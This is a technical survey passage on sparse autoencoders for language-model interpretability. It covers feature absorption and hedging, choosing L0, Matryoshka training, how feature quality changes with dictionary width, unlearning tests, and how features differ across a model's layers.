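A wide SAE can also merge independent concepts. Suppose the inputs are three shapes, each in three colours. A blue square activates two features in a dictionary with three colour features and three shape features, but only one in a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 separate features or 100 combined ones, so an SAE can merge the concepts only if it is wide enough. Leask and colleagues found evidence for this account in larger SAEs, where some features had directions resembling several features of a smaller SAE.

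A dictionary made only of combinations such as "blue square" has no feature for blue, even though each combined feature is precise, easy to explain and would pass most tests. If the language model handles colour and shape separately, the combined feature describes a pattern in the data but hides how the model represents it. A single feature better describes some combinations, such as "New York", which means more than "new" plus "York".

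Redundant alive features seem to share parts more often than they duplicate each other, since the near-duplicates that Michaud and colleagues found in a wide Gemma Scope SAE were all dead.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption arises when one concept implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so its activation contains a direction t for the word and a direction s for the first letter. In a simple model, t and s are perpendicular and have length one. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both features activate on "short".

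Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can do better by its own loss. It can move a share δ of the letter's direction into the feature for the word:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature | s − δt | s |
| "Short" feature | t | t + δs |

On "short", the general feature now has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

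which is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. On other words starting with S, the general feature works as before. The only change is in the L1 penalty on "short", which is proportional to 2 − δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is silent and one feature does the work of two.

The proof assumes that the specific feature's decoder vector can grow longer without raising the sparsity penalty, which many SAEs prevent. If the penalty accounts for this length, it is proportional to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so absorption lowers the penalty in those SAEs too. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but silencing the general feature frees one of its k places for another feature. In experiments with artificial data, Chanin and colleagues saw absorption with both L1 and BatchTopK SAEs.

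The artificial data also confirmed that co-occurrence causes absorption. An SAE with four features recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. When the specific concept occurred with the general one only 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature's value on the shared cases fell from 1 to 0.67 instead of to zero.

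Widening a dictionary adds specific features that can absorb a general one. Bussmann and colleagues show this in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature activates on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". The matching feature in an SAE with 1,000 features does not activate on "Lily", which has its own feature.

### The first-letter experiments

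Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real language models using first-letter identification, a task where the right answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. They then looked for matching features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. None of the SAEs had features that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

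One SAE at layer 3 showed why. Its "starts with S" feature activated on most words that start with S, but on "short" a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the general feature's similarity to the probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the letter's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Doing so had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the letter's direction from the feature, so the feature was supplying the spelling information.

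Chanin and colleagues count a token as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

- The probe identifies its first letter, but all the SAE's main features for that letter are silent.
- Another feature affects the model's answer clearly more than any other does.
- That feature's direction has some similarity to the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in the SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, at layer 12 of the same model.

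Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the letter features activate on wrong letters more often. At low L0, the features rarely activated on a wrong letter but missed many right ones, while at high L0 the reverse was true. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

The rates probably understate the problem on this task because they exclude cases where the general feature is only weakened or several features share the absorption. They also varied widely from letter to letter, and may not hold for a concept like sarcasm, since spelling is unusual in having thousands of words that each imply exactly one first letter.

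Whether absorption makes a feature bad depends on how the feature is used. The feature for "short" still detects its word reliably. The general feature is usually right when it activates, but its failure to activate is little evidence that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and warn against relying on such features to detect bias or deception. The most strongly activating examples would not reveal these missed cases, but a sensitivity test might. On a more favourable view, the SAE has lost no information, because its reconstruction still contains the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder could reveal which concepts imply which others.

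### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific features to absorb a general one, but it can cause hedging, in which an SAE with room for only one of two correlated concepts mixes part of the second into the feature for the first. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this to the reconstruction error, which is lower when the feature represents both concepts roughly than when it represents one perfectly.

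Take an SAE with a single feature and two perpendicular concepts, where the second occurs only with the first. Let a be the probability that the first occurs alone and b the probability that both occur. If the feature's direction makes an angle θ with the first concept, tilted towards the second, the squared error is lowest when

tan 2θ = 2b / a

The best angle is above zero if the concepts ever occur together. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, it is about 13 degrees, so the feature contains 0.24 units of the second concept for every unit of the first. This tilt reduces the error by 24%. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these probabilities, its feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first.

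If two concepts tend not to occur together and only one has its own feature, that feature acquires a negative component of the other concept. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this mixing, called hedging, in that case or when one concept implied the other. A strong enough penalty did prevent it when the concepts had a weak positive correlation.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low error |
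| Concepts with a feature | Both | Only one of the two |
| Required relationship | One concept implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones learned, their decoder directions should have shifted as they lost those parts. These shifts were far larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, than in wide ones, but even the widest SAEs, with 65,536 features, showed some hedging. In one case, the new feature activated on style sheet links in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for an HTML attribute used in such links.

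A hedged feature can still be useful, since its strongest examples mostly show the main concept. It is less pure than a split feature, because an unrelated use of the second concept can partly activate it, and steering the model with it also adds some of the second concept. Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature in a real SAE to be hedged to some degree, because even very wide dictionaries lack many concepts and most concepts correlate with others.

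### Too few or too many active features

Hedging also occurs in a wide enough dictionary if too few of its features can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial activations, where they knew how many concepts were present. The smallest test had five concepts, with two present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training mixed part of one concept into the features for the other four, which correlated with it.

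A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE mixed concepts in every feature. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which would have favoured the wrong dictionary here. With L0 set to 18, the SAE also mixed concepts, but many of its features were correct.

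Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the decoder. If a feature represents one concept, its decoder direction should be almost perpendicular to most activations, because the concept is usually absent, whereas a feature that mixes many concepts overlaps with many more activations. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few features also performed best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The default SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* have target L0s between 10 and 150.

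An L0 of 200 may not be right for every feature, since the first-letter features worked best at much lower values. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that at an L0 of 750 some features had become purer while others mixed more concepts. They suspect that each feature has its own best threshold, which a JumpReLU SAE can learn but a BatchTopK SAE can't.

The choice of L0 also complicates comparisons between widths. A wider dictionary covers more concepts, so more of them should be present on an average token. If L0 stays fixed as width increases, the wider SAE's L0 may be further below the right value for that SAE. Some of the faults that seem to come from width may therefore come from L0.

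### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary so that its first features must also work as smaller dictionaries on their own. For 65,536 features, they used nested dictionaries of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features as well as the full set. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

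L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features and L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss for dead features.

To see the effect on absorption, suppose in the earlier example that the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. On "short", the smallest dictionary can use only the general feature, and its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption doesn't reduce reconstruction error elsewhere in the smaller dictionaries to offset this, so training favours keeping the general feature active. General concepts also tend to move to the front, because they reduce the error on many tokens.

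The table compares SAEs with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested losses also increased training time by about 50%. Bussmann and colleagues found that, at higher L0s, the language model predicted text about as well with the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions inserted as with BatchTopK's. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also had fewer parts in common. In a separate comparison at a width of 36,864, a meta-SAE explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

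Automated interpretation scores were about the same for both designs, despite the tenfold difference in absorption. A general feature with a few gaps can still score well. The Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's audit of SAEBench found both tests unreliable. On a model trained to play chess, they had no clear advantage over other designs.

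Nesting brings back the problem with narrow dictionaries, because the first group of features is itself a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* shows that the general features in this group absorb positive parts of the more specific concepts. According to *HiPACE* (2026), if the smallest dictionary has only one feature, that feature aligns with the general concept only under extra assumptions about the data or the training.

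Absorption adds a negative component of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained ten SAEs for each setting, each with 32,768 features and five nested levels. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step towards the smallest level gave less splitting and better classifiers than ordinary or standard Matryoshka training, while absorption stayed low. But they show that one weight per level can't always balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

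Matryoshka training does not make the dictionary canonical either, because it doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training for all of Gemma Scope 2, so absorption rates from the first Gemma Scope may not apply to the newer SAEs.

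## Whether average feature quality falls as width grows

As dictionaries widen, the average live feature scores about as well on automated interpretation, the most common test. But it misses more of the text that fits its concept, and it is less likely to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random seed. These results don't conflict, because the tests measure different properties. The total number of good features almost certainly still rises with width.

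The table compares the main width sweeps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted the features shared by two training runs. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) suppressed SAE features to make language models forget facts about particular people.

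| Study | Model | Widths | Held fixed | Measure | Change as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2,048 and wider | k | Probe loss, token-pattern explanations, sparsity of effects on output | Mostly better |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | About 16,000 to 1 million | Target L0 | Automated interpretation | No significant change |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | About 65,000 to 1 million | Similar range of L0 | Sensitivity | From 0.92–0.94 to 0.85–0.87 |
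| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Several, including 32,768 | k and training tokens | Share of features that two runs have in common | Lower |
| Hatua and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 4,096 to 65,536 | L1 coefficient and training data | Selectivity of unlearning | From 3.08 to 6.06 |
| Hatua and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 4,096 to 65,536 | Training data | Selectivity of unlearning | From 2.34 to 2.03 |

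### Explanations stay about as accurate

On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that most of their measures improved with width at a fixed k. The best features were better at predicting the answers to yes-or-no tasks, token patterns described the average feature better, and removing a feature affected fewer outputs. These trends did not hold at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the activations.

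Some of these gains do not mean that the average feature improved. Probe loss uses only the best feature for each task, and a wider dictionary has more features to choose from. Suppose one feature in 10,000 detects sentiment well, whatever the width. The chance that a dictionary contains at least one is then about 19% with 2,048 features and 96% with 32,768. The output test removes features that are active on the sampled tokens, so it gives more weight to common features than to the rare ones that extra width adds.

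The token-pattern result does concern the average feature, but splitting may explain part of it, since narrow features are easier to describe with token patterns. Gao and colleagues also scored written explanations for 400 random features from each SAE and could not easily see a trend with width. Even in their widest dictionaries, they considered a large fraction of randomly chosen activations not yet specific enough to a single concept, especially on GPT-4.

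McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs of four widths on Gemma 3 1B, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. The wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but neither width nor L0 had a significant effect on automated interpretation. Chanin measured enough noise in a similar test that a small decline could have gone unnoticed here. The training method also included a Matryoshka loss and a penalty on very frequent features, so the result may not apply to SAEs trained without them.

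*SAEBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark suite of the same name, is slightly more favourable to width. It found that larger dictionaries generally made individual features more interpretable, although in designs without a hierarchy, larger dictionaries could be worse at isolating concepts. Both results can plausibly be true because automated interpretation hardly detects absorption. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) noticed a similar trade-off in SAEs for models that outline tumours in brain scans. Narrow dictionaries gave broader and less interpretable features, while wide ones gave clearer features but more splitting.

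### Features miss more cases

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0s from 20 to 200. The average feature failed to activate on 6–8% of new passages that fit its concept in the narrowest SAEs and 13–15% in the widest. At any given width, features were slightly more sensitive when L0 was higher.

Features in wider SAEs activate less often, so Tian and colleagues checked whether this explained the decline in sensitivity. They weighted the features to give every SAE the same distribution of activation rates. For example, if features in some range of rates were twice as common in one SAE as in the average SAE, each counted half as much. Sensitivity still fell with width after this weighting.

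The test omits 51% of features in the narrowest SAEs and 79% in the widest. This could bias the comparison, but probably not enough to reverse it. If the omitted features were equally sensitive at both widths, including them would still leave the widest SAEs with lower average sensitivity, unless the omitted features averaged above about 0.98. Many of the omitted features need more context than the short test passages provide, so this method can't measure them fairly.

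Tian and colleagues also report that sensitivity fell with width in all seven SAE designs they tried on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. These SAEs were smaller, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0s near 80. However, an appendix table lists an average sensitivity of about 0.98 at every width after filtering. Those figures may instead be the share of shortened examples that still activate the feature, since the filter removes features for which this share is below 90%. The larger Gemma Scope SAEs therefore provide stronger evidence of a decline.

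Absorption is a likely cause of the decline, but it can't be the only one, since sensitivity also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption. Splitting may contribute too. When a wide SAE divides a concept among several features, a new passage can look just like one feature's examples but activate another of those features instead.

### Fewer features reappear in a second run

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions both matched it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each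 case.

By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. The shared proportion fell as Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary while keeping k and the training data fixed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%, but in that comparison the language model differed as well as the width.

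Agreement between runs also fell as k rose and improved with longer training. Absorption should instead get worse at low k and with longer training, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason for the disagreement.

Features that only one run found scored lower on average in automated interpretation, but a significant fraction still scored well. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run activated on characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and scored 0.56.

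Agreement between runs falls as width grows, which suggests that the runs divide up the same activations differently, or that the wider SAEs needed more training. If each run were instead picking n concepts at random from a very long, fixed list of M, two runs would share a fraction n/M of their concepts, and agreement would rise with width.

More training probably would not remove the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. In SAEs trained on a billion tokens, increasing k from 32 to 80 raised that share from 5% to 12%. Only 0.3% of the features in an L1-trained ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 were unstable, but that SAE explained less variance than a TopK SAE with a similar L0.

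Gerasimov and colleagues also improved a dictionary without widening it. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the result. Its average automated interpretation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE, and it explained about as much variance as the ordinary one. The average quality at a given width therefore depends partly on which features a single training run happens to produce.

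### Unlearning as a practical test

Hatua and colleagues tested whether width helps with a practical task, making a language model forget one subject while remembering others. They fine-tuned four models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They then trained ReLU SAEs of five widths at every layer, and for each author to be forgotten, they did the following:

1. Compute each feature's average value on text about that author, minus its average on text about the authors to be remembered.
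2. Select the 50 to 500 features with the largest differences.
3. Multiply each selected feature's value by exp(−4c), where c runs from 0 for the smallest selected difference to 1 for the largest.

The most specific feature thus keeps 2% of its value. Selectivity is the resulting rise in prediction loss on the forgotten author divided by the rise on the other authors, so higher is better. The table also gives the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at SAE widths from 4,096 to 65,536 features.

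| Model | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity, forgotten author | Rise in perplexity, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

Width clearly raised selectivity in the two largest models, but the selectivity ratio doesn't show how strong each intervention was. On Llama, the widest SAEs damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors eight times as much as the narrowest ones did. The gain on GPT-2 Medium is doubtful because the ratio between its perplexity rises is about 2.5 at both widths.

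Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs help when they separate the features for the forgotten author from those for other authors. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both kinds of text divided by the number active on either. As the SAEs widened, overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.33 on Llama but stayed at 0.96 on GPT-2 Small. However, Llama's overlap had already fallen to 0.34 at about 16,000 features, and selectivity still rose from 4.35 to 6.06 as width increased further, so something besides separation must have contributed.

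Differences in sparsity may be part of the explanation. For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues used an L1 coefficient 16 times smaller for the widest SAE than for the narrowest, but they kept it constant for Llama. They also applied the penalty to the mean of the feature values. If that mean is taken over all the features, the penalty on each feature weakens as the dictionary grows. L0 therefore probably varied with width, and did so differently in the two model families.

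This experiment uses only the features most specific to one author, so it tests the best features for a task rather than the average feature. A wide SAE could do well on it even if most of its other features were poor.

### Rare features and average scores

With L0 fixed, the average activation rate of live features is L0 divided by their number. At an L0 of 50, it is about 0.3% with 16,384 live features and 0.005% with a million. Gao and colleagues found that the most typical activation rate also fell as they widened the dictionary.

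McDougall and colleagues found that rarer features scored slightly higher on automated interpretation in Gemma 3 1B. Adding rare features can therefore keep the average score steady even if some other features get worse. Part of the rare features' advantage may come from the test, which misses false positives from broad explanations, especially for rare features.

Rare features can still score poorly. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the stable features were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score. Many of the unstable ones responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. A rare feature lowers the average activation rate whether it responds to a specific chemical or to a few letters, though the two differ greatly in usefulness.

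Average scores also leave out dead features, which make up a much larger share of the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet than of the narrowest. Even if the same proportion of living features passed a test in both, the share of the whole dictionary that passed would be almost two-thirds lower in the widest.

### L0 and training tokens

Among the sweeps in the first table, only Paulo and Belrose's kept both L0 and the number of training tokens fixed. Gao and colleagues fixed k but generally trained each SAE until its error stopped improving, which takes more tokens at greater widths. Tian and colleagues compared SAEs over a similar range of L0, but the amount of training in Gemma Scope differed between widths. McDougall and colleagues fixed the target L0 and largely kept Gemma Scope's training method, so their token counts may also have differed. Hatua and colleagues trained every width on the same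 data but did not fix L0.

If L0 isn't controlled, its effect on feature quality can be mistaken for an effect of width. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 128 tended to score lower on automated interpretation than those with k = 32. The drop almost disappeared when a single SAE was trained to reconstruct well at every k up to 128. The effect of L0 therefore depends on the SAE's design, which may be why McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect.

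Any choice of how many tokens to train on also biases the comparison between widths. If a narrow and a wide SAE train on the same number of tokens, the wide one ends up less well trained, which could partly explain why agreement between runs falls as width grows. Training both to convergence takes more data for the wide one, so any improvement may come from the extra data as well as the width.

### How many features are good, and what the typical one is like

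The sensitivity study allows a rough estimate of how many good features a wide SAE has. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million. In the sample, 1,265 features passed the filters, scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation and activated on more than half of the new passages written for them. If the sample is representative, the whole dictionary has about 130,000 such features, twice the width of the narrowest SAE in the comparison. The true number is probably higher, because the filters removed most of the sample before testing.

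The share of the dictionary made up of good features is less certain. The same estimate amounts to only 13% of the dictionary, but this is a minimum because many untested features may be good. When much of the added width is dead, the share will usually fall. When nearly all the features stay alive, the result depends on the test. The share seems to change little when measured by automated interpretation, but it seems to fall when measured by sensitivity or agreement between runs.

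The typical live feature in a wide SAE activates less often than one in a small SAE, and it often represents a more specific concept. An explanation written from the text that activates it is about as accurate, but when the feature doesn't activate, there is weaker evidence that the concept is absent. This matters little to someone who wants a long list of concepts to investigate, but someone who wants a single feature to detect every case of a concept should measure its sensitivity first or choose a narrower SAE.

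## Interpretable features in early, middle and late layers

Features near a language model's input mostly respond to particular tokens and spellings. Features in the middle layers respond to broader meaning, and many near the output help determine the next token. Early features are the easiest to explain from the text that activates them, which can make late features look worse. But in a comparison of five layers, most of this difference disappeared when an AI agent revised the explanations. The features closest to the output also had the clearest connection between what activates them and how they change the output.

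### What features respond to at each depth

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied 50 features at each of five layers in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. They recorded what text activates each feature and which tokens become more likely when they amplify it. The table gives their impressions of each layer, with one example.

| Layer | Typical features | Example activates on | Amplifying it promotes |
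|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of words, capital letters, punctuation, word forms | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |
| 6 | Associations between words | Trucks | "load", "freight" |
| 12 | Coherent meaning with indirect effects on the output | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| 18 | Broader meaning | "get it right" | "first", "attempt" |
| 24 | Meaning close to the output | Eligibility for a program | "apply", "file" |

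Each layer contains exceptions to these tendencies. For example, one feature at layer 0 activates on the name of Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and promotes "Royal" and "King".

Features in deeper layers can depend on context, so testing tokens one at a time can miss what activates them. One feature at layer 18 did not activate on any of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary when each was presented alone. With "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to represent a good quality that is about to be discounted. In a test on 100 features, the agent had to go beyond its initial single-token search for only five, all at layer 18.

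The middle of Llama 3.1 8B has features for broad themes. At layer 15 of 32, He et al. found that features for wars, pandemics, climate change and other disasters had similar directions. Their wider SAE had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower one was a general feature for historical movements.

Heap and colleagues measured the same shift in Pythia models, where features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Ordinary written explanations of features are hard to compare across layers because their wording varies so much. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured language for describing features. Its descriptions are about as accurate as ordinary sentences but shorter and more consistent, so researchers can use them to measure how complex features are at each layer.

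### Choosing a layer

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest SAEs on layers at different depths. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough that it should contain many features, but not already specialised for predicting the next token. For GPT-2 small they used layer 8, which they describe as three-quarters of the way through.

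The two choices are compatible, since abstract concepts may persist in the residual stream long after the middle layer. A later layer can also contain whatever the model has computed since then. Zaher and colleagues found another possible advantage of later layers in Gemma 2, where widening the dictionary reduced the error fastest about five-sixths of the way through the model.

Another drawback of late layers is that reconstruction errors there seem to harm the model's predictions more. He et al. inserted SAE reconstructions at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE's design and width, this raised the prediction loss by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 and by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23, even though the layer 23 SAEs explained at least as much of the variance. A likely reason is that an error near the output affects the prediction more directly, and fewer layers remain to compensate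 for it.

The last layer seems to be a special case. He and colleagues applied their residual-stream SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which they had not used in training. Only the SAEs at layer 31, the last layer, became significantly worse. This supports the decision to avoid layers specialised for the output.

The best layer also depends on the task. In the unlearning experiments of Hatua and colleagues, no depth was consistently best.

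### Scores based on activating text

Several large SAE collections come with interpretability scores, but few of the published results compare layers. Lieberum and colleagues present ratings for SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. In a simulation test, the correlation between predicted and real activations was lowest at layer 20, so quality on this test did not fall steadily with depth. However, the comparison mixed SAEs with very different L0s.

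He et al. sampled 128 features from each of layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, for both TopK and ordinary ReLU SAEs. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly and rated how clear the pattern was from 1 to 5. In a manual check of some of these features, about 10% had no discernible pattern. This figure combines the three layers, so it doesn't show whether features in later layers were worse.

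McDougall and colleagues scored features at four layers of Gemma 3 1B, and report a link with activation rate but none with depth.

### Scoring the input and the output

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is more informative because it scores every feature in three ways:

- The input score tests an explanation of what activates the feature. A language model writes new prompts that fit the explanation and others that narrowly fall outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the fitting prompts that activate the feature and the near misses that don't.
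- The output score tests an explanation of which tokens the feature promotes.
- The functional score, from 1 to 5, is a language model's rating of how well the evidence supports a proposed connection between the two.

The output score is higher when an explanation covers tokens that become more likely and lower when the explanation covers tokens that become less likely. Suppose the explanation is "affectionate words", and amplifying the feature raises the model's score for "cute" by 3 and for "table" by 1, but lowers it for "gentle" by 1. The explanation covers 3 of the total rise of 4, but it also covers "gentle", which fell by 1, so its output score is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

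The agent revised an initial set of explanations for up to ten rounds, using the scores to decide what to change. The table shows the averages before and after revision, with the input scores calculated from the two published shares.

| Layer | Input score | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.23 → 0.68 | 2.92 → 3.94 |
| 6 | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 2.72 → 3.86 |
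| 12 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.28 → 0.66 | 2.94 → 3.92 |
| 18 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.62 → 3.94 |
| 24 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 3.68 → 4.28 |

Late features got lower input scores than early ones mostly because their first explanations were less accurate, not because the features were worse. Scores for the first explanations fell from 0.93 at layer 0 to 0.79 at layer 24, and most of this fall came from the near misses. At layer 0, 94% of them left the feature inactive, compared with 74% at layer 24, so the first explanations of late features were often wrong about where the concept's boundary lay. Revising the explanations, with the features unchanged, shrank the gap between the two layers from 0.13 to 0.02.

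Layer 24 had the highest functional score before and after revision. Its features also had the highest output scores at first, but revision raised the other layers' output scores to about the same level.

The ranking of layers is tentative. The agent kept the explanations that scored best on the same measures the table reports, which inflates the final scores. Small differences are also unreliable with only 50 features per layer, such as the 45 features that passed all three tests at layer 24 compared with 42 at layer 0. The functional score also depends on the judge. When a second language model rated the same evidence, its ratings differed from the first model's by an average of 0.53 points per feature, more than the 0.34-point difference between layers 0 and 24. Averaging over 50 features would remove most of the random disagreement, but not the effect of a preference for obvious connections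 that both models shared.

Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern is about how easy features are to explain, and that a deep feature isn't necessarily a better target for steering the model. A high input score at layer 0 isn't strong evidence of quality either, because features tied to single tokens are easy to explain, and Heap and colleagues found such features even in untrained models.

### Features whose role is to change the output

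An explanation based only on the text that activates a feature can miss what the feature does. Suppose a feature in a late layer makes "the" more likely as the next token. It might activate on "opened", "across" and "behind", which have no topic in common. Someone looking only at those words could conclude that the feature is meaningless, although its effect on the output is simple.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied automated interpretation to SAEs of several sizes and designs on two language models. They used intervention scoring, which tests whether the effects of changing a feature are interpretable, and it explained features that existing methods missed. Some features that fail the usual tests therefore have interpretable effects, but counting them at each depth would require a comparison across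 layers.

A feature that activates on a clear concept can still promote a different one. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features whose inputs and outputs both had good explanations. In 29% of them, the input and output expressed the same concept, as in a layer 24 feature that activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64%, the two concepts were different but related, and in 7% the evidence did not support any connection.

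These shares depend on how broadly one defines a concept. The layer 12 feature that links tourism to Malibu counts as connecting two concepts, but a looser definition could treat them as one. When two researchers sorted 40 features into the three groups, they agreed on only 70%. The shares are still a good reason to check a feature's output before assuming its label describes its role.

### Estimating a feature's role from the weights

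Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate what a feature reads and writes without running the model on any text. Let wᵢ be the encoder row of feature i and dᵢ its decoder direction. For each token t, let eₜ be the vector that represents t at the model's input, and uₜ the vector that the model uses to score t as the next token. They compute

input match = wᵢ·eₜ

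output match = Norm(dᵢ)·uₜ

where Norm is the model's final rescaling step. A high input match means that token t tends to activate the feature, and a high output match means that the feature tends to make t more likely.

The next test is whether a feature's best-matching tokens form a coherent group. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its matches are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens.

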